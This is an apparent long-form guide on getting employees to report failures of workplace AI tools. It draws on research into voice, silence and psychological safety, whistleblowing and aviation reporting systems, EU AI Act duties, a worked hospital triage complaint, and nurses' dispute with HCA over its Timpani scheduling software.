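Staff often fix the immediate problem and carry on. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson described this pattern among hospital nurses in 2003. When something went wrong, nurses usually found a way to give patients what they needed, but rarely told anyone who could remove the cause.

A call handler whose address software drops flat numbers may learn to ask for the number twice and type it in by hand. The ambulance then goes to the right door, and anyone who checks her records will find a correct address. But flat numbers can go missing again when a new colleague who doesn't know the workaround takes a call.

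An employee who works around a fault in AI software probably doesn't think she is hiding anything, because she believes she has solved the problem. Making her feel safer about speaking up would not change that. Her manager is more likely to find the fault by asking what she has to do to make the software work.

Other workarounds give people a reason to conceal the fault. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, an article about the WRITER survey, reports that 16% of employees were using AI systems that their employer had banned. Some blamed the poor quality of the approved systems. These employees can't easily explain what is wrong with the approved tool without revealing that they have used a banned one that works better.

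### Voice and silence have different causes

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argued that people speak up mainly to achieve something and stay silent mainly to avoid harm, and that separate psychological systems govern the two. Many researchers had treated silence as the absence of voice, so that whatever increased one should reduce the other. If Sherf and colleagues are right, voice should depend more on perceived impact (the belief that speaking up will change something) and silence more on psychological safety.

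A person either reports a particular fault or stays silent about it, but over a year the same person can do both often. A nurse may report nine badly placed buttons and keep quiet about two patients whom the alarm missed, which would put her high on both voice and silence. Her manager would see only the reports and think she speaks up all the time.

The first study in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* was a meta-analysis that combined results from 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice but only about 12,500 for silence. The correlation between voice and silence was −0.15, where −1 would make them perfect opposites and 0 would mean no relationship. How often people speak up therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold, so a manager can infer almost nothing about one from the other.

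Sherf and colleagues then compared how well perceived impact and psychological safety predicted each behaviour.

| | Share due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These percentages are shares of the variation in silence that the researchers could predict, which is only part of the variation between people. The 85% means that psychological safety predicted silence far better than perceived impact did, not that a lack of psychological safety causes 85% of silence.

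The second study followed employees for six months and found the same pattern, both between people and from month to month. Earlier voice and silence did not predict how safe or influential people felt later, which counts against the idea that speaking up makes people feel safe. The pattern also held in an unpublished replication that controlled for each person's general tendency to pursue rewards or avoid threats. Repeated surveys still can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new manager might change how safe people feel and also ask them more questions.

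At the hospital with the sepsis alarm, reassurance alone may not get staff to report problems. A manager who promises that nobody will suffer for criticizing the alarm addresses only the fear. A nurse who reported a missed patient last spring and heard nothing back also needs some sign that reports are followed up. Someone could look up the case and tell her what they found, even if the alarm worked as intended.

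A hospital that visibly acts on suggestions may receive many of them, yet nurses who think criticizing the alarm is dangerous may still say nothing about it. Sherf and colleagues recommend separate measures, such as visibly acting on suggestions to encourage voice and protecting staff from punishment to reduce silence.

Withholding concerns may also harm staff. Speaking up and staying silent together predicted some of the variation in burnout, and silence accounted for 92% of that portion. Burnout may also cause some of the silence, since exhausted employees have less energy to raise difficult subjects.

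### How far psychological safety helps

In the largest body of evidence on psychological safety, it is moderately correlated with speaking up. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples representing more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Among individuals, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.31 with speaking up, based on eight samples and 4,758 people. The correlation was higher for sharing information (0.52) and learning behaviours (0.62). People also felt safer when they had clear roles, supportive colleagues and good relationships with their leaders.

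A correlation of 0.31 leaves about 90% of the variation in voice unexplained. Another serious objection to this whole literature is that it consists mostly of correlations between survey answers. Employees who like their boss may say they feel safe, they speak up and their team does excellent work, without any of these causing the others.

Frazier and colleagues' comparisons show how much correlations with psychological safety can depend on how studies measure them. The correlation with task performance was 0.40 when someone rated performance subjectively, but only 0.07 when researchers had an objective measure. The correlation with good leadership was 0.45 when the same person supplied both ratings and 0.29 when different people did. Published studies also found a higher correlation with task performance than unpublished ones (0.54 versus 0.19), which suggests that weak results often go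 unpublished.

The figure for voice may be less inflated than these. Voice is one kind of helpful behaviour beyond the job description, and for such behaviour as a whole, it made no significant difference whether the same person supplied both ratings. Even so, a rating of how readily people speak up is a poor substitute for a count of the faults they reported.

Correlations also don't show whether managers can raise psychological safety. *Managing Culture*, a doctoral dissertation (Fernández Castro, 2025), describes an experiment that tested this at Sandoz, then the generic medicines division of Novartis. Fernández Castro ran the experiment with Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe, and they knew of no earlier field evidence on what causes psychological safety. Their main analysis covered 4,349 employees in 544 teams, randomly divided into three groups.

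Team managers in two groups received an email encouraging regular one-to-one meetings, along with a one-page guide and several reminders over six weeks. One group's guide was on asking about each person's needs and aspirations, and the other's was on removing obstacles to each person's work. Managers in the third group learned only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

Employees then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they could safely give colleagues feedback and that their team valued differing views. The average was initially about 83. The guide on individual needs raised it by 1.7 points (14% of a standard deviation) compared with the third group. The guide on obstacles raised it by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

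In the third of teams that had felt least safe, the guide on needs added 4.9 points, more than the average gain. In the middle third, the guide on obstacles did better and added 2.9. Teams in the top third already scored above 90 and had little room to improve. The researchers regard these comparisons as exploratory, but sending a few emails takes little effort. The effect was probably larger where managers followed the advice. Employees in both groups that received guides reported more frequent meetings with their managers.

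The experiment is less encouraging about getting AI failures reported. In a separate question about the company as a whole, employees rated the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". Neither guide changed the score significantly, and the guide on needs moved it by only 0.1 points. Similarly, a nurse who trusts everyone on her ward may have to take a complaint about software to the IT department or the purchasing office, where her manager's goodwill protects her less.

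*Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a study by researchers who were particularly interested in whether psychological safety could lead people to report misconduct. The study measured how employees felt about speaking up, but not how many problems they reported. Its participants were office staff in fields such as drug development and sales, who may have more freedom to disagree than call handlers do.

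### What research on voice leaves out

Morrison's 2022 review of 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021 identifies some large gaps, the biggest of which concerns ethical problems. Researchers have tended to study speech that helps the organization, and their standard questionnaires don't cover reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud. An employee who finds that a recruitment tool marks down older applicants would be reporting possible discrimination if she spoke up, so it would be risky to assume that she will behave like someone who wants to suggest improving a form.

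Industrial relations scholars complain instead that voice research ignores unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in some countries. Morrison partly concedes this. Call handlers who are afraid to criticize a monitoring system themselves may do so through their union. A researcher who counts only informal remarks to a manager would record them as silent, and the manager might make the same mistake.

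A good relationship with a manager encourages people to speak up, but a very close one can discourage them, perhaps because a nurse doesn't want to make trouble for a friend. Researchers have proposed so many inconsistent explanations of how leaders affect whether people speak up that Morrison finds it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders".

Staff who are very satisfied or very dissatisfied with their jobs tend to speak up more than those in between. The first people to complain about an AI system may therefore be those who already dislike their jobs, while moderately satisfied colleagues who have seen the same failures say nothing. A manager could then mistake valid warnings for general discontent.

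### Evidence from employees who use AI

Several recent studies link psychological safety to adopting AI or intending to use it, which is different from reporting its failures. Team members who don't fear looking foolish may eagerly try a new research tool but may still not tell the developer when it invents references.

The WRITER survey is more relevant because it covered harmful AI output. HRreview reports that 28% of employees surveyed had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten felt unsafe telling anyone at their company about such behaviour because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

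The executives may be less mistaken than this contrast suggests. If 30% of employees feel unsafe, up to 70% may feel safe, so an executive who thinks employees are generally comfortable could be right about most of them. But a failure may still go unreported if the only employee who saw it is afraid to speak up.

The percentages also don't show how many failures went unreported, because some people who feel unsafe still report problems. The two employee figures don't show whether the people who saw harmful output were the ones who felt unsafe.

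WRITER, an AI company, has a commercial interest in the subject. *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) presents WRITER's own product as an answer to the problems in the survey, and a high rate of dangerous output can help a company that sells AI with tighter controls. WRITER carried out the survey with a research firm, Workplace Intelligence, between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026.

Accounts differ on which countries the survey covered. HRreview describes the respondents as British. WRITER's press release lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany. The page for the full report, WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), leaves out Ireland and Benelux and adds Australia. Quoting the 28% as a figure for Britain or any other single country would be unwise.

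The choice of respondents limits the results more than the confusion over countries does. The survey included only employees who used generative AI at work, so it missed anyone who had given up on the tools. About half of the 1,200 respondents were managers. The respondents worked in departments such as finance, legal, marketing and sales, so the survey can't show how nurses or drivers feel. These workers often have less power than a finance manager, and more of them may be afraid to report a failure.

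## Choosing how staff can report

Most organizations that deploy AI need more than one way for staff to report problems, because every channel misses something. If a call handler reports a software fault to her supervisor, the supervisor can ask questions at once but may be the person who chose the software. An anonymous hotline hides her identity, but whoever takes the message may know nothing about the system and have no way to ask her which call went wrong.

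### Six channels

| Channel | Useful for | Often misses | Who controls the record | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Early doubts, poor fit with the work, anything that needs a conversation | Faults that several teams see separately | The manager, if anyone writes it down | The manager chose the system, or forgets to pass the message on |
| Existing incident system | Harm and near misses that need a formal investigation | Small errors that staff correct in time | The safety or quality department | The form takes too long, or has no way to mark a case as involving AI |
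| Confidential or anonymous hotline | Cover-ups, retaliation, pressure to follow the system | Technical details that would let someone reproduce the fault | The compliance department, often with an outside company | Investigators can't reach the reporter or don't understand the software |
| Report button and reason field in the AI tool | Single wrong outputs, with the data and software version attached | Objections to using the tool at all, and problems seen by people without a login | The deployer, the developer or both, depending on their contract | Staff click the first reason listed, or nobody reads the reports |
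| Union or safety committee | Workload, monitoring and objections that many staff share | Urgent faults | The union or the committee | It meets too rarely, or the fault gets lost in a wider dispute |
| Outside body | Serious risks that the employer ignores, and faults at many workplaces | Local detail | A regulator or independent operator | It lacks the staff or the power to act |

If report buttons appear only on alerts, staff can't use them to report cases the AI missed. The Epic model missed many patients with sepsis, and a nurse who noticed one would have had no alert to click on. A hospital should therefore also put a button on the patient's record.

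Requiring a reason for every override can also push nurses towards accepting bad recommendations, so a hospital can make the reason field optional, or sometimes ask for a reason when nurses accept a recommendation.

A committee can deal with objections that aren't about a single output. For *Invisible Bystanders*, the UTS Human Technology Institute talked to Australian nurses, retail workers and public servants in early 2024 and found that employers were not consulting them about AI. The workers knew little about AI at first, but they raised detailed ethical, legal and practical problems once they had a chance to discuss it. The institute suggests an AI works council for each industry. That might suit shop workers whose employer has no union, but it would be a slow way to report a broken checkout.

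### How aviation collects reports

The best-known outside channel is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Before it existed, a warning could easily lead to no action. AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from a US pilots' association, says United Airlines reported an incident that foreshadowed the 1974 TWA crash before it happened, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it didn't know what to do with the information.

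The FAA started a voluntary reporting scheme in April 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the scheme works.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else describes a hazard or mistake on a form and sends it to NASA instead of the regulator.
2. NASA screens the report. It passes information about crimes or accidents to the relevant authorities with the names still attached. If a hazard is urgent, it removes the names and alerts the FAA and others promptly.
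3. One strip of the form contains the reporter's identity, which lets NASA's staff get in touch if they need to know more. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. Except for crimes and accidents, it keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. AOPA mentions that the reports refer to airports as "ZZZ", which has become a joke among pilots.
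5. NASA publishes its findings for the FAA, the aviation community and the public.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, again except for crimes and accidents. If it learns about a violation in some other way, it will still waive the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation in the previous five years, and the person must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can formally find that a violation took place.

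This limited immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report their own mistakes, and NASA (2017) counted over 1.3 million reports since 1976. But the system's staff have struggled to keep up. Linda Connell, who ran the system until early 2018, told InvestigateWest, a news organization, that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. They fully processed only 20% of the reports, by contacting the reporter, writing a summary and adding the report to a public database. Connell said funding had been flat since 1997.

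### What carries over to AI

A hospital could easily adopt the returned strip. An analyst could use a nurse's name to ask her questions and then delete it from the report. Removing everything else that might identify her is harder. Reproducing a fault in AI software may require the patient's record, the exact time and the software version, and if only two nurses worked that night, the time narrows it down to two people. A hospital can usually promise confidentiality, meaning that few people will know who reported, but it often can't promise anonymity.

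A hospital could also offer something like limited immunity by promising not to discipline a nurse who promptly reports that she followed a wrong recommendation, except in cases of recklessness or crime. The promise has to hold even if her manager finds the same mistake in the tool's logs, or she gains little by reporting it. The hospital should tell her that its promise doesn't bind a court or a licensing board.

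An outside operator makes more sense for a group of hospitals than for one. Hospitals that use the same triage software may see the same fault, and a shared operator could notice it sooner than any of them. The developer shouldn't be the only operator, because it has a reason to play down faults in its own product. If the operator publishes what it finds, hospitals that never sent a report can check their own systems. Each published case should include the software version, since a developer may change the program soon after the report.

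### Do more reports mean more trouble?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies that received more reports tended to have fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and to pay less for them. These findings may reassure managers who worry that a busy reporting channel is a sign of a badly run organization, or that it creates documents that could be used in court.

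*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by the same researchers, gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. They compared companies whose use of their internal reporting systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five-sixths of the others do.

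| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

The researchers think reports let managers deal with problems before they become expensive. That is plausible, but good management could also explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. For example, companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less. The researchers adjusted for related differences between companies, but they couldn't randomly assign which companies received more reports.

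The researchers also couldn't read the reports, 54.9% of which concerned personnel matters such as harassment, while only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. So the study can't show that reporting AI faults prevents lawsuits, let alone injuries. But it gives a hospital's board some reason not to be alarmed when reports about a new tool increase.

### Named and anonymous reports

The reports that Stubben and Welch studied came from customers of NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. A report counts as substantiated if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct. NAVEX calculated each organization's share of substantiated reports and took the median.

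| Reports | Median share substantiated |
|---|---|
| All | 44% |
| Named | 50% |
| Anonymous | 34% |
| By phone hotline | 33% |
| By web form | 39% |
| By other routes, generally in person | 60% |

Organizations confirm about a third of anonymous reports. That is a lower rate than for named reports, but a hospital that ignored anonymous reports would still miss many true ones. Investigators often can't question anonymous reporters, because at the typical organization only 31% of them ever return to the system to follow up, so the lower rate doesn't show that they are less honest.

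Anonymous and named reports also tend to be about different subjects. Overall, 40% of discrimination reports were anonymous, compared with 30% of health and safety reports. Organizations confirmed 32% of the discrimination reports and 64% of the health and safety reports, perhaps because discrimination is harder to prove. So some of the gap in confirmation rates between named and anonymous reports probably comes from what they are about.

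How people report also matters, since hardly anyone who reports in person is anonymous. Web reports do better than phone reports, even though a larger share of them are anonymous (a median of 71%, against 50%). A web form may prompt people for details that they leave out on the phone.

NAVEX leaves out cases that closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably close that way more often, so the figures may make them look better than they are. The data also come from NAVEX's own customers and have no category for AI. The gap between anonymous and named reports could be smaller for AI, because an investigator who knows the time and the patient can look up what the system did without asking the reporter, but nobody has shown this yet.

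Hotlines are also too slow to rely on alone. The median organization took 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before. If a triage tool is sending patients to the wrong queue, nurses can't wait a month for the case to be closed.

### Pooling many small reports

A hospital might receive 40 reports about one AI tool in a year, none serious enough to investigate on its own. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose combining such reports in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences. An administrator analyzes the combined reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and takes action if a worrying pattern emerges.

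The AI's developer, the organization deploying it or an outsider can run the reporting system. The developer can fix the AI but may prefer to ignore the reports. An outsider such as a charity can bring in journalists or lawyers, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money. A deployer such as a hospital usually can't change the AI, but it can change how staff use it and press the developer for a fix.

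In one hospital-run example, clinicians in a large US hospital system gave feedback on an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed this feedback in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*. They found that transcription errors might put patients at risk, especially errors about medication and treatment, but could not tell how large the overall risk was. One wrong dose looks like a slip, but many similar reports could show, for instance, that a scribe has trouble with medicines that patients take on a schedule.

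Collecting reports in one place does not ensure that anyone acts on the problems they reveal. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks and other companies, which have to respond to each one. Academics have found troubling patterns in its complaint database, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from these findings.

US health agencies, by contrast, monitor vaccine reports for side effects that occur more often than expected. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk seemed limited to younger men. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by group from the start could have revealed this sooner.

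Suppose, for example, that 15% of the patients a hospital's triage tool assesses are over 80, but nurses' reports about the tool involve 20 patients, 12 of them over 80. If age affected neither the tool's errors nor the nurses' reporting, the hospital would expect about three of the 20 to be over 80. It should check how the tool handles older patients, although nurses may just watch them more carefully.

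Pooled reports can't provide an error rate, since 20 reports could come from 25 errors or from 500. People may also flood the system with complaints to get rid of a tool they dislike, or not bother to report errors. Dai, Raji and colleagues concede most of this. They mostly argue for pooled reporting rather than test it, and they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

### Records that can be traced to a person

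More detail makes pooled reports more useful, but people may be less candid if someone can trace the details to them. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, want companies to record cases where a rule failed, so that AI systems can take account of exceptions that experienced staff already know. They warn that their method could discourage staff from admitting to such cases. They cite a study of photocopier technicians who learned by swapping stories about difficult repairs. A technician might admit a mistake to a colleague over lunch but not want it in a searchable database, where a manager deciding on layoffs could find it years later.

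If staff stop reporting, the organization may conclude that it has nothing left to learn. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability", and a formula they give shows how it could happen. Let *p* be the chance that the next case reveals a new kind of problem. If *T* cases in a row reveal none, the organization can be 95% confident that *p* is no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/*T*)

After 300 such cases, the limit is about 1%. But the calculation assumes that the cases are independent, conditions stay the same and people report the problems they see. If nurses are hiding new problems, the hospital learns very little from 300 cases with no reported problems.

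Li and Zhao present no data on how much traceable records reduce reporting. They suggest deciding whether anyone needs the reporter's name, who may read the original account and whether to keep it separate from disciplinary records. They don't recommend making everything anonymous, because organizations sometimes need to hold people accountable. Deleting the name after follow-up, as NASA does, would help. A hospital would also need to stop managers from using the button's data in appraisals, since the software probably records who was logged in.

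### AI that listens to employees

Some employers now use AI to gather concerns from staff. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes an experiment that would randomly assign about 2,000 consultants at a global consulting firm to a weekly conversation with an AI agent, a survey with a human coach, or no organized way to speak up. The paper was accepted for presentation at a strategy conference in October 2026, but it reports no results.

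Tamme and Levin suspect that AI could collect more useful suggestions but leave people feeling less heard. The firm's existing weekly survey had a 60% response rate in 2025. In a one-month sample, only about 19% of surveys included a written comment, so there may well be room for improvement.

Even a positive result would be weak evidence about reporting AI failures, because the study's main outcome is consultants' performance ratings. The study would also link what each consultant tells the AI to those ratings. The researchers need that link, but if an employer kept it in everyday use, staff would have good reason to be careful about what they said.

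### Legal duties of deployers

The EU's AI Act classes software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, along with much of the software that employers use to recruit, manage and monitor staff. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or basic rights. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output.

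The Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk system at work. It doesn't require employers to consult them, though some national laws do. It doesn't require a report button either, but a hospital probably couldn't monitor a triage tool properly without hearing from its nurses.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer should check the amended text for its system's date, especially if its triage tool is also a medical device.

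The EU's Whistleblower Directive generally requires employers with at least 50 workers to have a confidential internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive forbids retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and Article 85 lets people complain to a national authority. A nurse who thinks a tool is poor but doesn't allege a breach of the law may not have this protection, so the hospital's own policy should cover her.

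In the United States, legal protection for staff who raise concerns depends largely on the state and the employer. California, for example, forbids hospitals from retaliating against staff who report suspected unsafe care. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. Staff at AI developers may have separate protections.

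The right to report a bad AI recommendation does not include the right to override it. If neither state law nor a union contract gives nurses the right to override AI, a hospital can grant it in its own policy. The policy should say that nurses may depart from a recommendation when their clinical judgement supports it, and that an override alone is not a reason for discipline.

### A minimum for one triage tool

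If the hypothetical hospital installs one AI tool in its emergency department to recommend how urgently each patient needs care, it can probably manage with four reporting channels, three of which need little new software.

The first reporting channel is a 24-hour phone line to someone with the authority to switch off the tool. A nurse who sees the tool rank several patients with chest pain as low priority should override it, look after the patients and then call.

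The second way to report is a button, on both the recommendation and the patient's record, for errors that can wait until the next day. It should save the data as they were when the tool made its recommendation. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, a senior US nursing leader, describes a patient whose heart rate rises from 87 to 125 over six hours. An investigator who saw only the final reading might blame the tool for missing a rise that came after its recommendation.

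The hospital can use its existing incident system for harm and near misses, with an added checkbox for cases that involve the tool. The fourth channel is a confidential web form that goes to someone outside the emergency department and lets anonymous reporters answer follow-up questions. The same page can give contact details for the union and the regulator.

Three nurses may report the same fault in three different ways, so one person should enter reports from all four channels in a single list, leaving out names. A triage nurse and a nurse who specializes in information systems should review the list together. As Goettl points out, the specialist can explain how an alert moves through the records, while the triage nurse knows what happens when it arrives during a patient assessment. Some nurses will only mention a problem to the nurse in charge, who should be able to add it to the list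 in under a minute.

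## Turning an objection into checkable claims and ranking them

A nurse in the hypothetical hospital's emergency department writes in the confidential web form, "The triage tool keeps putting old people who've had a fall at the bottom of the queue. It did it again last night with a man on blood thinners. We've been a nurse short ever since it came in, and everyone knows that's why they bought it." Whoever keeps the hospital's list of reports has to turn this into claims an investigator can check, and decide how soon to check them.

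### Recording and splitting an objection

Some reports need action before the paperwork is done. Blood thinners make a head injury more dangerous, so someone should find out right away where the man is and whether a doctor has examined him. If the tool could harm another patient before the next working day, the report should go straight to the person who can switch the tool off.

The intake officer (the person who handles new reports) should then save the nurse's exact words. A summary such as "unhappy with triage tool and staffing" would omit her mention of blood thinners, which may be the best clue to the fault. If she reports by phone or in a corridor, the officer can write down what she says and read it back to her.

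Her message contains four claims: that the tool ranked one man too low, that it generally ranks older people too low after a fall, that the department has been a nurse short since it arrived, and that the hospital bought it to run the department with one nurse fewer. For each claim, the officer notes what she saw, when, how often, what harm could follow and what would show the claim to be false.

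| Claim | What she saw, and when | How often | Possible harm | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranked the man too low | His place in the queue at about 2 a.m. | Once | Bleeding in the brain that nobody treats | Experienced triage nurses, knowing only what staff knew when he arrived, rank him equally low |
| It ranks older people too low after a fall | Three or four patients since March | Weekly, at a guess | Late scans, deaths | The tool and experienced nurses disagree no more often about these patients than about others |
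| The department is a nurse short | Four nurses on nights instead of five | Most nights | Slower care for everyone | Rotas have as many nurses per patient as before |

Budget papers might settle the fourth claim, about why the hospital bought the tool. Management should give the nurse an answer, but it won't show whether the tool ranked the man correctly.

The last column is the hardest to fill in, and the officer should do it rather than the nurse, because many staff already believe they need solid data before they may speak. The officer can then ask her, "If we found this, would you agree you'd been wrong?" If she says no, the officer has probably misunderstood her. She might explain that the ranking was reasonable given the information the tool had, but that the triage form has no box for blood thinners. That is a different claim, which anyone can check by opening the form.

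When nobody can think of a result that would count against a claim, the claim may be an objection of principle, or it may be too vague to check yet. The hospital should answer an objection of principle without sending an investigator.

The officer should also keep what the nurse saw separate from her explanation of it. Some caseworkers in Douglas County attributed surprising risk scores to criminal records, which the tool didn't use. If the nurse adds that the developer must have trained the tool on young people, she may still be right about the man in the queue even if that explanation is wrong.

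### Keeping motive apart from content

Suppose the nurse lost her regular Thursday shift when the department went from five nurses to four. That alone would make her want the tool gone. The officer should record this in a separate field and keep it from the investigator until the investigator has checked whatever the records can settle. Two experienced colleagues can judge how urgently the man needed care without knowing who complained or why.

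People who dislike a tool often watch it more closely than anyone else, so they may be the first to notice a fault. They also tend to remember its failures and forget the patients it ranked correctly. So the nurse's account of the man on blood thinners may be accurate, even though the word "keeps" is a poor estimate of how often such errors happen.

A report should carry less weight when only the speaker's word supports it and the speaker would benefit from making it whether or not it was true. For example, a call handler facing discipline for slow calls might say the software froze. If the software keeps no record of freezes, her supervisor should give this less weight than the same statement from a colleague with nothing at stake, then start recording freezes so that the next dispute doesn't depend on anyone's word. A report also deserves less weight if the speaker could have caused the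 failure, for instance by leaving boxes on the form empty.

A report is also more credible when it goes against the reporter's own interest, as when a nurse who campaigned for the triage tool says it is missing patients. The hospital should consider the interests of whoever answers the complaint too. A department head who promised the board savings from the tool has as much reason to find it sound as a nurse who opposed it has to find it faulty, so the hospital should ask both for records.

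### When someone only senses that something is off

Staff often notice a change before they can describe it. A nurse may say only that the triage tool has "been funny lately". Similarly, some OpenAI testers felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off before the company released it and then withdrew it.

The officer can ask about the last time she had the feeling and go through it with her in order, covering what was on the screen, what she had expected to see and what she did next. The officer can then ask about a recent patient for whom the tool seemed fine, because the contrast may reveal a difference she hadn't noticed. The officer can also ask whether anything else changed at about the same time, such as the software version, the form or the kind of patients coming in.

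If the officer asks a leading question, such as "Is it worse with older patients?", the nurse may agree out of politeness, and the hospital will investigate a claim that came from the officer. The record should separate what she said before the officer asked questions from what she said afterward.

If she still can't say what is wrong, she can keep notes for two weeks. Each time she has the feeling, she writes down the time and the patient's number before she learns the patient's outcome, because otherwise she will mostly remember the hunches that came true. Experienced colleagues then review her cases mixed with some similar ones, without knowing which are hers.

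Suppose she notes 12 patients, and the reviewers think the tool ranked five of them too low, compared with two of 24 others. She has probably noticed something real, and the reviewers can look for what the five have in common. If they find only one error among her 12, her feeling was probably not about the rankings. The officer should still leave the report open and set a date to ask her again, since she may have sensed a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

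### The dispute over Timpani

A dispute at HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, involves a similar mix of claims. HCA developed its scheduling software, Timpani, with Palantir, which also works for US immigration enforcement and the military. *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), an article in HCA's own magazine, explains that the software takes in thousands of inputs, such as staff preferences, skills and scheduling rules, and runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for a unit. HCA launched Timpani at nine sites in 2023 and now has it in more than 130 hospitals, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

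Nurses' complaints drew wider attention in autumn 2026. In October, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported complaints from several locations about staffing and ignored shift preferences. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published in November as research for the AI Now Institute, drew on focus groups with nurses. It begins with a fictional nurse, a composite of real experiences, who can't find anyone able to override the scheduling system and so works a shift she had asked not to work.

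El Financiero reports that nurses in that research said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a brief Chinese news item about the same research, adds that the nurses blamed Timpani for leaving one intensive care shift badly short of staff. This is a serious claim, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for it.

The complaints have also become part of union campaigns. 1199SEIU's *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* lists refused leave, changed schedules, lost wages and disciplinary marks. The union gave HCA six pages of contract proposals about Timpani and read out members' text messages. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that nurses from HCA hospitals planned a December 2 protest in Tampa to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir,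 which they claim are meant to cut staffing.

HCA had answered similar criticism in August. Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for an HCA hospital, who said that nurses helped create Timpani and that it accommodates their preferences. She called it a resource for nurses and nurse leaders that "does not independently make scheduling decisions".

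Most of the complaints fall into three kinds, and HCA probably holds most of the data that would settle them.

| Kind | Complaint | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Nurses don't get the shifts or days off they ask for | Each request and its outcome, by unit, before and after Timpani |
| Preference | They can't take paid leave | Each refusal, the reason for it, and whether a person or the software made it |
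| Workload | They work six shifts in a row | The schedule as Timpani first generated it, every later change and who made it, and payroll records |
| Workload | Schedules change without warning, which costs them pay or gets them disciplined | The time of each change and notification, alongside pay and disciplinary records |
| Patient safety | Timpani recommends too few nurses | Recommended and actual staffing, compared with the number of patients, how ill they were and the hospital's own staffing standard |
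| Patient safety | It doesn't allow for specialized training | The skills recorded in Timpani, the nurses' personnel files and the skills each shift needed |

NYU Rory Meyers College of Nursing's *Scheduling is Everything* (2025) describes a study that found scheduling practices significantly affect nurses' job satisfaction. HCA reported in 2025 that nurses got the days off they asked for 98% of the time, when about 7,000 staff were using Timpani each day. If each of them had made one request per schedule, about 140 requests would still have been refused each time, so the company's figure and the nurses' complaints could both be true. The refusals might also be concentrated in a few units. The 98% figure doesn't cover paid leave or the choice between day and night shifts.

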